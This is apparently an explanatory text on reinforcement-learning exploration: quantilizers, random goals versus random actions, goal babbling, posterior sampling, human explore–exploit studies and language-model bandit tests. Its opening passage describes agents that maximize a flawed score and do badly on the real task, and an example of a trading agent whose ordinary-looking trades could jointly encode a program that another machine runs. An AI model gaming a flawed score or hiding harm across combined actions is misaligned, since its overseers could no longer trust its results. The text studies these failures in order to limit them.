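Whether the agent draws whole plans or single steps also matters, because drawing step by step can take it further from the base distribution. If it uses a quantilizer with q = 1/8 for each of two choices, it can make a particular pair of choices 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it draws both choices together as one plan, it can make that pair at most eight times as likely. With ten separate choices at q = 0.1, a particular sequence could become ten billion times as likely.

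This causes no problem if the harm from the separate choices adds up, because each choice stays within its own limit. But some harm depends on the combination of choices. A trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, and either action would be ordinary. Over a million minutes, its choices could encode another program, which a computer recording the trades might then run. An agent that draws a whole sequence of trades at once keeps its guarantee against this kind of harm, but it has far more possible plans to rank.

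Carey examines another assumption, that the agent's score may leave out costs but not large benefits. Suppose half of an employee's usual actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The benefits and costs cancel out on average, so imitating the employee is safe. But if the harmful actions have slightly higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee when hidden benefits and costs can both be unlimited.

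He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one task, people controlled a hopping robot, and the score measured how far the robot leaned forward instead of how far it traveled. In all three tasks, programs trained to maximize the flawed score did well on it but badly on the real task, and the quantilizers did better on the real task. Compared with simple imitation, the quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings was clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

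Carey's programs had to learn to imitate the best of a limited number of recordings, and a learned imitation may give a strange action more probability than the people it imitates would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which studies a related way of keeping an agent close to a trusted policy, recommends an imitator that gives actions low probabilities when it is uncertain and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. The version it describes would take too much computation to run, and people might have to keep supervising it. One contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

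## How does pursuing random goals differ from taking random actions?

A quantilizer stays closer to its base distribution if it draws a whole plan at once instead of drawing each step separately. Similarly, an exploring agent usually gets farther by heading for a randomly chosen destination than by choosing each step at random, because random steps mostly cancel each other out.

### Steps that cancel out

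A robot starts at the closed end of a long corridor. At each move, it goes one cell forward or one cell back with equal probability, except at the closed end, where it can only go forward. When it is x cells from the start, a random step changes the square of its distance to (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which average x² + 1. The squared distance therefore grows by 1 per move on average, and the robot needs an average of N² moves to get N cells away for the first time. Getting 100 cells away takes an average of 10,000 moves, whereas a robot that decides to go there and walks straight to it needs 100.

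This comparison favors the second robot, because it happened to pick the farthest cell as its goal. If it instead walks to one random destination after another, chosen from all 100 cells, it needs 100 draws on average to pick the last cell. Its trips average about 33 cells, so it takes about 3,300 moves to get there, which is only three times as fast as moving at random. But about one destination in nine is at the 90th cell or beyond, so the robot gets that far after about 300 moves, compared with 8,100 for a robot that takes random steps. Random goals take an agent into distant regions quickly, though they may be slow to reach one particular spot.

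With the epsilon-greedy rule, an agent is even less likely to go far by chance, because it usually takes the action that looks best. Suppose it currently prefers to go back and acts randomly 10% of the time. Half of its random actions go forward, so each move has a 5% chance of going forward. The chance that its next ten moves all go forward is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

In temporally extended epsilon-greedy, when the agent acts at random, it also draws a number of steps and repeats the action that many times. If every repetition lasts ten moves, the same agent has a 5% chance of advancing ten cells each time it chooses. A robot that always moves at random, but in runs of ten, takes an average of 1,000 moves to get 100 cells away, instead of 10,000. In 2020, Will Dabney, Georg Ostrovski and André Barreto tested a version in which most repetitions are short and a few are very long,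 as in some models of how animals search for food.

An agent can repeat an action without knowing anything about its surroundings, but this helps only where the action keeps taking it somewhere new. If a corridor turns left after 30 cells, a robot that repeats "forward" will end up pushing against the wall, while a robot that has a destination and knows the way will turn the corner.

### Random goals in a video game

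Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018), in *Goal-oriented Trajectories for Efficient Exploration*, built a program that learns how to reach different places in the first level of Super Mario Bros. They divided the screen into a grid of 16 by 14 squares. For each square and each of six actions, such as jumping or moving right, the program estimates how soon Mario could reach the square if he took that action now. A square he would reach with his next step scores 1, and the score is multiplied by 0.9 for every further step, so a square 15 steps away scores about 0.23 and one 30 steps away about 0.05. Each step Mario takes helps the program improve its estimates for every square, including those he was not heading for.

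To explore, the program picks a random square that it estimates is 15 to 30 steps away and heads for it, with a time limit 50% longer than the trip should take. A separate part of the program tries to score points. If the two parts chose different directions, Mario might run back and forth, so about half the time the program picks only from squares that fit the next move the score-seeking part would make.

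The researchers first switched off the score-seeking part and let Mario explore for two million steps. With random goals, he almost reached the flag at the end of the level and got much farther than he did with random actions. They then trained the full program for five million steps and compared it with one that sought points the same way but explored by epsilon-greedy. The program with random goals reached the flag 31 times and the other five times. In the last third of training, the random-goal program's scores were about 60% higher.

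This was an early result from one level of one game, and the task was made easier by letting the program read Mario's position from the console's memory. But the result agrees with the corridor calculation, and it shows that an agent can benefit from random goals while still learning how to reach them.

### Motor babbling and goal babbling

Random movements also cancel out in a body with many joints. *Recode*, an online tutorial by the researcher Fabien Benureau, simulates four flat robot arms with 2, 7, 20 and 100 joints. Each arm is one meter long and has equal segments. A command sets the angle of every joint, which determines the hand's position.

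If every segment points in a random direction, the arm itself has the shape of a random walk, with n steps that are each 1/n of a meter long. The typical distance between the hand and the base is then

√n × 1/n = 1/√n meters

If the joints could turn freely, the typical distance between the hand and the base would be 71 cm for two joints but only 10 cm for 100. The tutorial's joints can bend no more than 150 degrees either way, so neighboring segments point in slightly similar directions, and the typical distance for 100 joints rises to about 12 cm. About 98% of random postures leave the hand within 24 cm of the base, a circle that covers only about 6% of the area the arm can reach.

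The arm can fold up in far more ways than it can stretch out. The hand can reach the point one meter straight ahead only with every joint straight, but if the arm has three or more joints, the hand can return to the base in infinitely many postures. Even for the seven-joint arm, trying every combination of joint angles at 10-degree intervals would take more than 27 billion commands, and the tutorial's limit is 5,000.

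Motor babbling means learning to control a body by trying random motor commands. In the tutorial, 5,000 random commands covered most of the two-joint arm's range, but with 20 or 100 joints the hand stayed near the center. Goal babbling means learning by trying to reach random outcomes. The tutorial's version repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random point from a square two meters wide, with the base of the arm at its center.
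2. Find the earlier command that put the hand closest to that point.
3. Copy its joint angles, changing each by a random amount of up to 15 degrees.
4. Carry out the new command and record where the hand goes.

The program has no information about the arm's geometry, and it begins with ten random commands so that it has something to copy. After those commands, the hand of the 100-joint arm has probably never been more than 24 cm from the base, but more than 95% of the points in the square are farther out. Almost every goal therefore leads the program to copy one of its most stretched-out postures, and when a random change stretches the arm further, the program builds on that posture in pursuing later goals. Motor babbling can't build on a lucky command this way, because it draws each command independently of earlier ones.

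Goal babbling covered much more of the range of the larger arms, though not all of it. In one posture, the 20-joint arm had a loop that began at the 11th joint. Undoing it would have required a large coordinated movement, and the small random changes only pulled it tighter. The tutorial suggests simulating the arm more realistically, since a real arm can't pass through itself to form such a loop.

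Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed goal babbling in 2007, and several groups had working versions by 2011. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) tested it on a physical robot that could discover how to use tools. The robot had a four-jointed arm and sat in front of two joysticks. The right joystick controlled a toy robot, which could hit a tennis ball. The ball lit a lamp when it moved fast enough and set off a sound when it touched the edge of its arena, but the robot with the arm started with no information about any of these connections.

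The robot kept track of 15 things, including its hand, the joysticks and the ball. It had no influence on eight of them, such as a toy that was out of reach. A goal was a path for one of the 15 to follow during a five-second movement. The researchers compared five ways of exploring:

- In the first, the robot made random movements.
- In the second, it picked one of the 15 things at random and drew a random path for it.
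- In the third, it drew random paths for the ball only.
- In the fourth, it practiced with the hand, the left joystick, the right joystick, the toy robot, the ball, the light and the sound, in that order and for equal periods.
- In the fifth, it drew a random path for one of the 15 things, and usually picked things it had recently become better at controlling.

Each trial lasted 5,000 movements, or about ten hours. Random movements took the hand to many different places but had little effect on anything else. Drawing goals only for the ball was no better, because the robot kept aiming at the ball before it could work the joysticks. The fixed order succeeded only in the trials where the robot discovered the next object in time. The second and fifth methods did best, with similar results, and only they discovered the light and the sound.

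The second method did surprisingly well, given that more than half of its goals involved things the robot could not influence. This seems to be because trying to move one thing sometimes moved another. The robot hit the left joystick in about 10% of its random movements but almost never hit the right one. When it tried to move the left joystick, it moved the right one about 5% of the time, and when it tried to move the right joystick, it moved the toy robot about 15% of the time. A random goal can therefore teach the robot something even if it fails to reach that goal.

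There were only three trials of each goal-based method and one of random movements, so small differences between the methods mean little. But finding the light and the sound is a large difference, and random movements seem very unlikely to have led to them in 5,000 tries.

### Planning toward random facts

A goal can be a statement as well as a place or a path. *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) used statements such as "the robot is holding the blue block". In logic, a simple statement of this kind is called a literal, so the method is called goal-literal babbling. The program knows which statements it can make and which actions it can take, but not what the actions do. It learns rules about their effects and uses the rules to plan.

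One test environment has locked rooms with keys lying around. At first the program has no rules, so it can't plan a way to reach any goal. It takes a random action, which moves it to another location, and from that one move it infers too broad a rule, that it can move anywhere. Next it draws a goal, to be where a key is, and an action to take there, picking up the key. It carries out a two-step plan and learns what picking up a key does. Later it draws a goal that requires entering a locked room. The plan fails, and the program corrects its rule about moving.

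Chitnis and colleagues argue that planning with rules that may be wrong works well for exploration, because a failed plan shows the program where its rules are wrong. It is worse if the rules make a possible goal look impossible, because the program would then never try it. The program therefore takes a random action whenever it has drawn a certain number of goals without finding a plan. The researchers proved that, under fairly mild conditions, it will never get permanently stuck in one part of its environment.

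The method was tested in six simulated environments, with ten runs in each. In every environment, some version of it learned to solve planning problems with less experience than the rival methods, which included taking random actions. In some environments, it needed up to about 100 times less. One of these requires the program to fetch a key before it can see what is behind a door. A goal beyond the door directs it to fetch the key and open the door, while random actions would have to produce the whole sequence by luck.

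The program chose goals only from statements that had never been true before, a restriction the researchers found essential. How specific the goals were also mattered. In an environment where a driver travels between cities and may get a flat tire, one version used general goals that combined up to two statements without naming particular cities. After a few random steps, nearly every such combination had already occurred, and the program had no new goals left. A version that named particular cities still had places to visit and did much better.

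### One goal instead of many

In all these experiments, random goals did better than random actions. But an agent with one difficult task might do better still if it never chose goals at random. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) tested this in *A Single Goal Is All You Need* with three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. In one task, the robot had to move a block from one bin to another. The program received an example of the finished state, but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, and tried to reach that state in every attempt.

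The tasks were far too hard for random actions, which did not succeed once in 600,000 attempts at each robot-arm task or in 400,000 attempts at the maze. The single-goal program first succeeded after the following number of attempts, on average over five runs:

| Task | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Find the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
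| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

It also succeeded more often, in all four tasks, than a program that drew its goals at random from a human-designed set ranging from easy to hard. Before its first success, it had learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It learned different techniques in different runs. In one, the robot pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, and in another it lifted the block and gently dropped it.

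Liu and colleagues had expected the program to fail, because until it reaches the goal it has no sound basis for estimating which actions lead there. They found that its success depended on how it learned. It used contrastive learning, which turns each state into a vector (a list of numbers) and gives similar vectors to states that tend to follow one another. Other kinds of learning program rarely reached the goal when given the same single goal, and changing how the contrastive program compared states and goals removed its advantage.

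Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, worked out why a fixed goal can produce exploration. Let ψ(s) be the vector for a state s and ψ(g) the vector for the goal, both of length 1. The similarity of the state to the goal is the inner product

ψ(s) · ψ(g)

which is 1 if the vectors are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers showed that, under certain assumptions, a program that tries to reach the goal will in effect seek out states with a high similarity.

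Before training, all states have nearly the same vector, so they all look like the goal. Training has to make the states the program visits distinguishable. Whatever their vectors have in common doesn't help, so training gradually removes it, including the part they share with the goal. States the program has visited without success therefore stop looking like the goal, and the program moves on to unvisited ones. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the program follows that path again. This resembles posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true, because in both cases experience narrows down what the agent still considers promising.

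Several experiments support this account. When the researchers gave one patch of a four-room maze the same vector as the goal, the program detoured to it even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the program avoided that room. The program still explored one room after another when they gave it an imaginary goal, a random vector that did not belong to any place in the maze. But when it drew its goals uniformly from the maze, it failed to explore effectively.

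The imaginary goal was random too, but the researchers drew it once and kept it. The effect of random goals can therefore depend on how often an agent draws a new one, as well as on which goals it draws from. In a corridor, an agent that chose a new random destination after every step would be moving almost at random again.

Forestier and colleagues' robot learned little when all its goals involved the ball, which seems to be the opposite result. But that robot could only copy and adjust earlier movements, and until it had moved the ball, its memory gave it no way to tell which movements had come closer to moving it. The contrastive program updates what it has learned about every place it visits, so even a failed attempt changes where it goes next. It pursues a single goal only when it acts. When it learns from past attempts, it uses many goals, because it treats states it reached by accident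 as goals too. Its actions are still partly random, because it draws each one from a probability distribution.

The approach has since scaled to longer tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) used no rewards or demonstrations to train a program that stacks up to eight simulated cubes. Well-known exploration methods that reward a program for finding surprising situations never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. The new program computes waypoints, which are states between its current state and the goal. It determines how many it needs, then heads for the farthest one it estimates it can reach. With a fixed number of waypoints, it made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

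For most of these tasks, the researchers gave the program various goals during training. They also tested it in two mazes where the goal was always the most distant spot. It succeeded more often than any of the five programs it was compared with, three of which never reached the goal. The program derives its intermediate goals from the final one, with only a little random variation.

### Choosing goals deliberately

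If an agent knows what it ultimately wants to achieve, it can choose intermediate goals that are likely to help. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, give each candidate goal g a score based on how achievable, how new and how relevant it is. The candidates are states that the program has already reached at least once. If s₀ is the starting state and g* is the final goal, the score is

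α × [V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α) × [V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)]

V estimates how easily the program can get from one state to another, and σ measures how uncertain that estimate is. The first bracket favors goals the program can reach but has not yet mastered. The second favors goals from which the final goal seems close, or might be close given the uncertainty. The program adjusts α so that it reaches about half the goals it sets itself, because it learns little from goals that are much too easy or too hard.

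Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this new method in mazes with two to six dimensions, comparing it with several others, including drawing goals uniformly from the places the program had reached. The methods that ignored the final goal could solve two-dimensional mazes but always failed in more than three dimensions, even with 50 million steps. The new method solved mazes with up to six dimensions.

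The number of places to explore grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A maze ten cells wide in every direction has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. A program that picks random goals from the whole maze has to explore most of those cells, while one that knows roughly which way to go can stay close to a path. The corridor at the start of this section has only one dimension, so it makes random goals look better than they would in a complicated environment.

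An agent can't direct its actions toward a task it doesn't yet know. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, trained programs to reach any state in three small environments. They compared three ways of choosing goals: uniformly at random, in rarely visited places, and at medium difficulty. In the simplest environment, a grid with a cliff, all three methods found the best route slightly sooner than a program that learned from rewards.

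Medium difficulty was a poor guide for choosing goals on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent slips and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Even a perfect player would often miss some of the goals there. The agent's success rate made those goals look half-learned, so it kept practicing them even though it had nothing more to learn. Choosing goals uniformly at random avoided this problem.

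### What random goals cost

An agent that draws goals at random will waste some of its attempts on goals it cannot reach. In the cliff environment, 10 of the 48 cells are part of the cliff, and stepping on one sends the agent back to the start, so about a fifth of uniformly drawn goals are impossible. The tutorial on robot arms also tried drawing points from a square 20 meters wide, but a one-meter arm can reach less than 1% of that area. A square only one meter wide is too small, because no goal in it requires the arm to stretch out fully. The tutorial's solution is to draw from an area somewhat larger than the one the hand has already covered, and to enlarge it as the hand gets farther.

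Chitnis and colleagues filter out goals that their program's current rules make impossible, such as making two statements true when they cannot both be true. In their tests, this saved computing time but did not change how much experience the program needed.

Other goals are possible but needlessly specific. Åström and colleagues used a game in which a car has to build up momentum to climb one of two hills. The car only has to reach the top, at any speed, but their program's goals specified both a position and a speed, so it counted arriving at the wrong speed as a failure. Its average success across many goals rose during training, but its success at any particular goal went up and down, perhaps because learning one goal made it forget another. This is a drawback if the agent needs to do one thing reliably.

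Random goals are also limited to the kinds of goal the agent can represent. Pardo and colleagues' program could aim to reach any square on the screen but not to throw a turtle shell, although the game awards points for that. The simulated arms could aim to put the hand in a certain place but not to turn it a certain way. In each case, a programmer decided what would count as a goal, much as the programmers of the text-game agent decided which commands it could draw. Each goal also specified only one outcome rather than a complete ranking of everything that could happen.

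Finally, random goals do not replace random actions entirely. Even the method that chooses its goals deliberately still uses them.

| Source | What the program draws as a goal | Where it still acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| *Recode* | A point for the hand to reach | In the first 10 of 5,000 commands, and in small changes to later ones |
| Forestier and colleagues | A path for one of 15 things | In 10% of movements, and in small changes to the others |
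| Pardo and colleagues | A square on the screen | In 10% of steps at first, falling to 5% |
| Chitnis and colleagues | A statement to make true | Whenever it finds no plan |
| Diaz-Bone and colleagues | Nothing, since it picks the goal with the highest score | From the moment it reaches its goal until the attempt ends |

Random actions give a program its first experiences, and goals help it build on them, but only if random actions sometimes do something useful. Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, tested goal-literal babbling in a simulated kitchen with up to 2,523 possible actions and about 1,600 statements that could be true or false. Baking two soufflés can take more than 26 steps. With 2,523 actions, the chance of picking two particular ones in a row at random is about one in six million, and most of the goals the method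 draws at random have little to do with baking.

Goal-literal babbling did badly in this kitchen. Feng and colleagues got much better results when they first gave the program an example of every important effect, then steered it toward goals that would expose mistakes in its rules. Both kinds of help came from software that already had the correct rules, so the experiment shows what good guidance could achieve but not how an agent could find it alone. Feng and colleagues suggest that a person or a language model might provide the first examples instead.

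## Does exploration need randomness?

Even programs that choose their goals deliberately usually take some random actions. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need to, because it could work out what it might learn from each action and how useful that knowledge would be, and explore whenever the benefit outweighed any loss from exploring.

### What an ideal explorer does

A diner has two evenings left in town. Her usual dish has a utility of 6. A dish she has never tried is equally likely to have a utility of 10 or 0, and one meal will tell her which. If this were her last evening, she should order the usual dish, because the new one has an expected utility of only 5. With two evenings, she can compare two plans:

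- If she orders the usual dish both times, she gets 6 + 6 = 12.
- If she tries the new dish tonight and orders the better one tomorrow, she can expect 5 + (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6) = 13.

Trying the new dish costs her 1 tonight, but it raises the expected utility of tomorrow's meal from 6 to 8. That increase of 2 is the value of information. If x stands for what she might find out, and EU(a | x) for the expected utility of option a once she knows x, then

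value of information = Σₓ p(x) × maxₐ EU(a | x) − maxₐ EU(a)

She should explore because 2 is more than 1. Tossing a coin to decide would only lower her expected total to 12.5.

Whether she should try the new dish depends on how many evenings she has left. Suppose the dish could be worth at most 8 instead of 10. Trying it would lower tonight's expected utility by 2 and raise that of each later meal by 1. With two evenings left, including tonight, she should not try it. With three it makes no difference, and with four or more she should.

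A policy that makes this calculation correctly at every step, starting from the agent's own probabilities, is called Bayes-optimal. It maximizes expected utility but does not guarantee that the agent will learn which option is best. Suppose the diner gave the new dish only a 10% chance of being worth 10, and otherwise 0. Trying it would lower the expected value of tonight's meal by 5 and raise that of each later meal by 0.4. With fewer than 13 evenings left after tonight, she would never try it, even if it was in fact the best dish on the menu.

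One meal settles the question in this example. If the quality of each dish varied from night to night, she would need a plan for every series of good and bad meals. With two dishes and two possible results each evening, 20 evenings can go in 4²⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. She could shorten the work by counting only the good and bad meals for each dish, but such shortcuts are harder to find when an action also changes which actions are available next. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues note in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) that the computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Osband and Van Roy warn in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) that approximating the ideal calculation directly can fail badly.

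### A chain that pays only at the end

Practical agents therefore use simpler methods. Osband and colleagues compare several of them on a task where a boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Each move takes the boat down one row and one cell to the left or right, so an attempt lasts N moves. A chest sits in the bottom right corner, and the boat can open it only by going right on all N moves. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of -1. Going right every time also carries a total penalty of 0.01, while going left carries none.

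Every cell has two buttons, one for each direction. The agent doesn't know which is which until it has pressed one, and the arrangement differs from cell to cell.

An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ. For N = 20, it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. For N = 50, it needs about 1.1 quadrillion.

An agent that only exploits what it knows may never open the chest. The possible treasure and bomb cancel out, so the chest has an expected value of 0, and going right carries a small penalty. Even an agent that values information can fail if it looks only one move ahead. Once it knows which button is which in the first cell, going right from there brings a small penalty and no immediate information. The agent needs what Osband and colleagues call deep exploration, which takes into account what an action will let it learn later.

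Epsilon-greedy does not explore deeply either, because it decides separately at each move whether to act at random. In the boat task, the agent estimates that going left is better, so it reaches the chest only if its random actions take it there. It needs at least as many attempts as an agent that always acts at random.

Optimistic methods assume the best that the evidence allows. They make their choice once per attempt:

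1. Collect all the environments that are still plausible given what the agent has observed.
2. Find the one in which the agent could do best, and the best policy for it.
3. Follow that policy for the whole attempt.
4. Record what happened and drop any environments that no longer fit.

An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure, so it goes right wherever it knows how. When it reaches a cell with unknown buttons, it either guesses correctly and goes on or learns which button to press next time. It therefore opens the chest within about N attempts. It could always press the first button in an unfamiliar cell, so its guesses do not have to be random.

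Posterior sampling uses chance, but only to choose what to believe for the time being. The "posterior" is the set of probabilities the agent gives to its hypotheses after taking the evidence into account. Before each attempt, the agent does the following:

1. Draw one possible environment at random, in proportion to its current probability.
2. Work out the best policy for that environment.
3. Follow the policy for the whole attempt.
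4. Update the probabilities with what happened.

In about half its attempts, the agent draws an environment with treasure and heads for the chest as an optimist would. In the rest, it draws one with a bomb and keeps away, so on average it needs up to twice as many attempts as the optimist.

| Method | Attempts needed to open the chest | With N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2ᴺ on average | 1,048,576 |
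| Exploitation only, or looking one move ahead | May never open it | May never open it |
| Optimism | Up to about N | 20 |
| Posterior sampling | Up to about 2N | 40 |

Posterior sampling works here because the agent keeps to one hypothesis for a whole attempt. Suppose it already knew what every button did but drew "treasure" or "bomb" afresh before each move. To reach the chest, it would have to draw "treasure" 20 times in a row, a 1 in 1,048,576 chance, the same as if it pressed buttons at random. Osband and colleagues point out that a method published in 1998 had this weakness because it took a new sample at every step. An agent that pursues random goals has the same problem if it changes its goal too often.

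The task is an extreme case, designed to make random actions fail. Many real tasks give some reward for partial progress. The bomb is also a mild punishment, since the agent loses only one point and can try again. Some mistakes do more harm or can't be undone.

### Why sample hypotheses if optimism is faster?

Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the boat task gives no reason to prefer posterior sampling to optimism. They argue for posterior sampling on larger problems, where the optimist's second step becomes very difficult because it requires searching through all plausible environments and all policies together. Posterior sampling only has to find the best policy for one environment.

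Optimism takes less computation if the agent is optimistic about each part of the environment separately, but the agent then becomes far too optimistic about the whole. Suppose a bus takes the agent to one of 100 towns, all equally likely, and its estimate of the reward in each town is typically off by 1 point. The errors partly cancel, so the average over all the towns is typically off by only about 0.1. An agent that optimistically adds 1 point to every town's estimate raises the average by 1 point, about ten times the typical error. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of towns. Posterior sampling draws some values that are too high and some that are too low, so their errors also partly cancel. In Osband and Van Roy's simulations of a similar problem, the optimistic estimates became very inaccurate as the number of places grew, but the sampled ones remained stable.

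There is also a mathematical reason why posterior sampling learns well. Let M be the true environment and μ* the best policy for it. Let Mₖ be the environment the agent draws for attempt k, and μₖ the best policy for that one. V(μ, M) is the expected reward from following policy μ in environment M. The agent's regret, meaning the reward it misses by not knowing the truth, is then

V(μ*, M) − V(μₖ, M)

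Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, start from the fact that the agent draws Mₖ from the same probabilities it gives to the true environment. Given those probabilities, V(μ*, M) and V(μₖ, Mₖ) must be equal on average. We can therefore replace one with the other:

E[regret] = E[V(μₖ, Mₖ) − V(μₖ, M)]

The right side is the difference between what the agent expected from its policy and what the policy is worth. On average, then, the agent can lose a lot only when its predictions are wrong, and those attempts give it evidence to correct them. The proof averages over environments using the agent's starting probabilities, so its guarantee is weaker if those probabilities were badly wrong.

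In a large environment, the agent can't compute the posterior exactly. Osband and colleagues approximate it by adding random noise to the agent's recorded experience and fitting its estimates to the altered data. The noise makes little difference where the agent has plenty of experience, but it can greatly change the estimate for an action the agent has hardly tried, so the agent sometimes assigns such an action a high value.

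How well a program approximates the posterior can greatly affect how well it explores. *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (2024) tested several methods on a chain with a reward of 0.001 at one end and a reward of 1 at the other. Each program had 100,000 steps to learn. The new sampling methods explored effectively, while the other methods' scores dropped drastically on longer chains.

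Neither optimism nor posterior sampling adjusts for how much time is left. On her last evening, the diner would order the new dish with probability 0.5 under posterior sampling, for an expected utility of 5.5. Under optimism she would order it for certain, for an expected 5. The Bayes-optimal choice gives her 6. With two evenings left, optimism happens to match the Bayes-optimal total of 13, but posterior sampling gives 12.25.

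Both methods can also miss an easy way of learning. Suppose only one of the 20 unfamiliar dishes on a menu is good, and a waiter will tell the diner which one if she gives up a meal to talk to him. An agent that always acts as if some hypothesis were true will never talk to the waiter, because under every hypothesis the best action is to order the good dish. It will try the dishes one by one and find the good one after about ten meals on average, whereas a Bayes-optimal diner with enough evenings ahead of her would ask first. Osband and colleagues accept that far more efficient exploration is possible in some such problems.

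### How people explore

Psychologists distinguish two ways people explore. In directed exploration, a person chooses an option because she knows little about it. In random exploration, her choices become more variable, so she sometimes takes an option that looks worse.

The two are hard to separate in everyday choices, because people return to options they like and so know more about them. In 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues addressed this problem with the Horizon Task. Participants play two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. The computer dictates the first four plays, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. Participants then have either one free choice or six, and they know which. The researchers analyze only the first free choice, because after it they no longer control how much participants know about each machine.

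If people use directed exploration, having six choices left instead of one should make them more likely to choose the machine they have seen only once. If they use random exploration, it should also make them more likely to choose the machine with the lower average when they have seen both machines twice. Wilson and colleagues found both effects. Of 30 people, 25 gave more weight to information when they had six choices left, and 28 made more variable choices. With six choices left, people picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was eight points lower. An ideal player would also have favored the less familiar machine, but by less, and would not have varied its choices at random.

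Directed and random exploration also seem to depend on different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that how much people discount later rewards is related only to directed exploration.

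But variable choices are not necessarily random, because a person might be responding to some detail of the game that the researchers overlooked. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested this by showing people each set of four opening plays twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If people respond only to what is on the screen, they should make the same choice both times, whereas if they pick the worse machine 30% of the time purely by chance, their choices should differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the pairs.

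The 65 people in the analysis fell between these two extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that what was on the screen accounted for at least 14% of the variability, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%. The other 86% is an upper limit on the random part, because it includes the effects of anything else that differed between the two occasions, such as where people were looking or whether they were scratching their noses. The method also tends to underestimate the part that isn't random.

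Both parts of the variability grew by about the same proportion when people had more choices left. This could happen if people explore by paying less attention to reward rather than by adding noise, because everything else that influences a choice would then count for more. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* supports this explanation. For older adults, who explore less randomly, *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* points instead to a change in how much evidence people need before they choose. Both results can be true, since the first concerns the number of choices left and the second concerns age.

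Slot machine experiments can't show whether people consider what lies beyond their next choice when they explore, because choosing a machine doesn't lead anywhere new. In *On the computational principles underlying human exploration*, Fox, Dan and Loewenstein (2023) asked 418 people to explore a maze of rooms on a screen and learn how the rooms were connected, with no reward. The first room had two doors. In one version, the first door led to a room with six further doors and the second to a room with only one. To use all seven further doors equally often, a person would have to choose the first door 86% of the time. People chose it 57% of the time. When the split was five to two, they chose the door with more beyond it 55% of the time. When it was four to three, they showed no clear preference, choosing that door 51% of the time.

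About half the people in the six-to-one maze tended to avoid the door they had used on their previous visit to the larger room. They chose the first door 61% of the time, while the others showed no clear preference. In a second experiment, careful explorers like these had a weaker preference when the extra doors were further away. So some people look ahead when they explore, but on average not very far or very strongly.

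Researchers also disagree about what directs people's exploration. In a task with three options, tracking the average and the uncertainty of each means remembering six numbers. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* found that a model with a simple bonus for options people had not seen before explained their choices better than one with a bonus for uncertainty. The best model also included some choices that ignored value, much as epsilon-greedy does. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that people sometimes avoid the options they know least about. People may therefore prefer the less familiar slot machine out of a rough habit that happens to suit the Horizon Task, rather than because they estimate the value of information.

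### How language models explore

Language models often explore too little. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), they tend to settle on an option that has already worked and neglect the rest.

A test called *TextBandit* (2025) is a good example of why this is risky. In its simplest version, one option wins a token 65% of the time and the other 30%, and the model is told only in words whether it has won. Suppose an agent tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average. There is a 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% chance that the better option loses on its first try and the worse one wins. The better option's average is then zero and the worse one's will always stay above zero, so the agent will never go back to the better option.

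A language model's exploration can also depend on what the options are called. A classical learning program behaves the same whether two slot machines are labeled "A" and "B" or "gold mine" and "swamp". *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names and the surrounding story bias how language models explore. This bias can help when the names are informative, as they often are in ordinary life, but a misleading name could keep a model from trying the best option.

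In *When Greedy Wins*, models did better after imitating expert play or after reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over more reliably to new kinds of slot machine. But both kinds of training also biased the models toward exploitation, so a higher score on such tests doesn't prove that a model has learned to explore.

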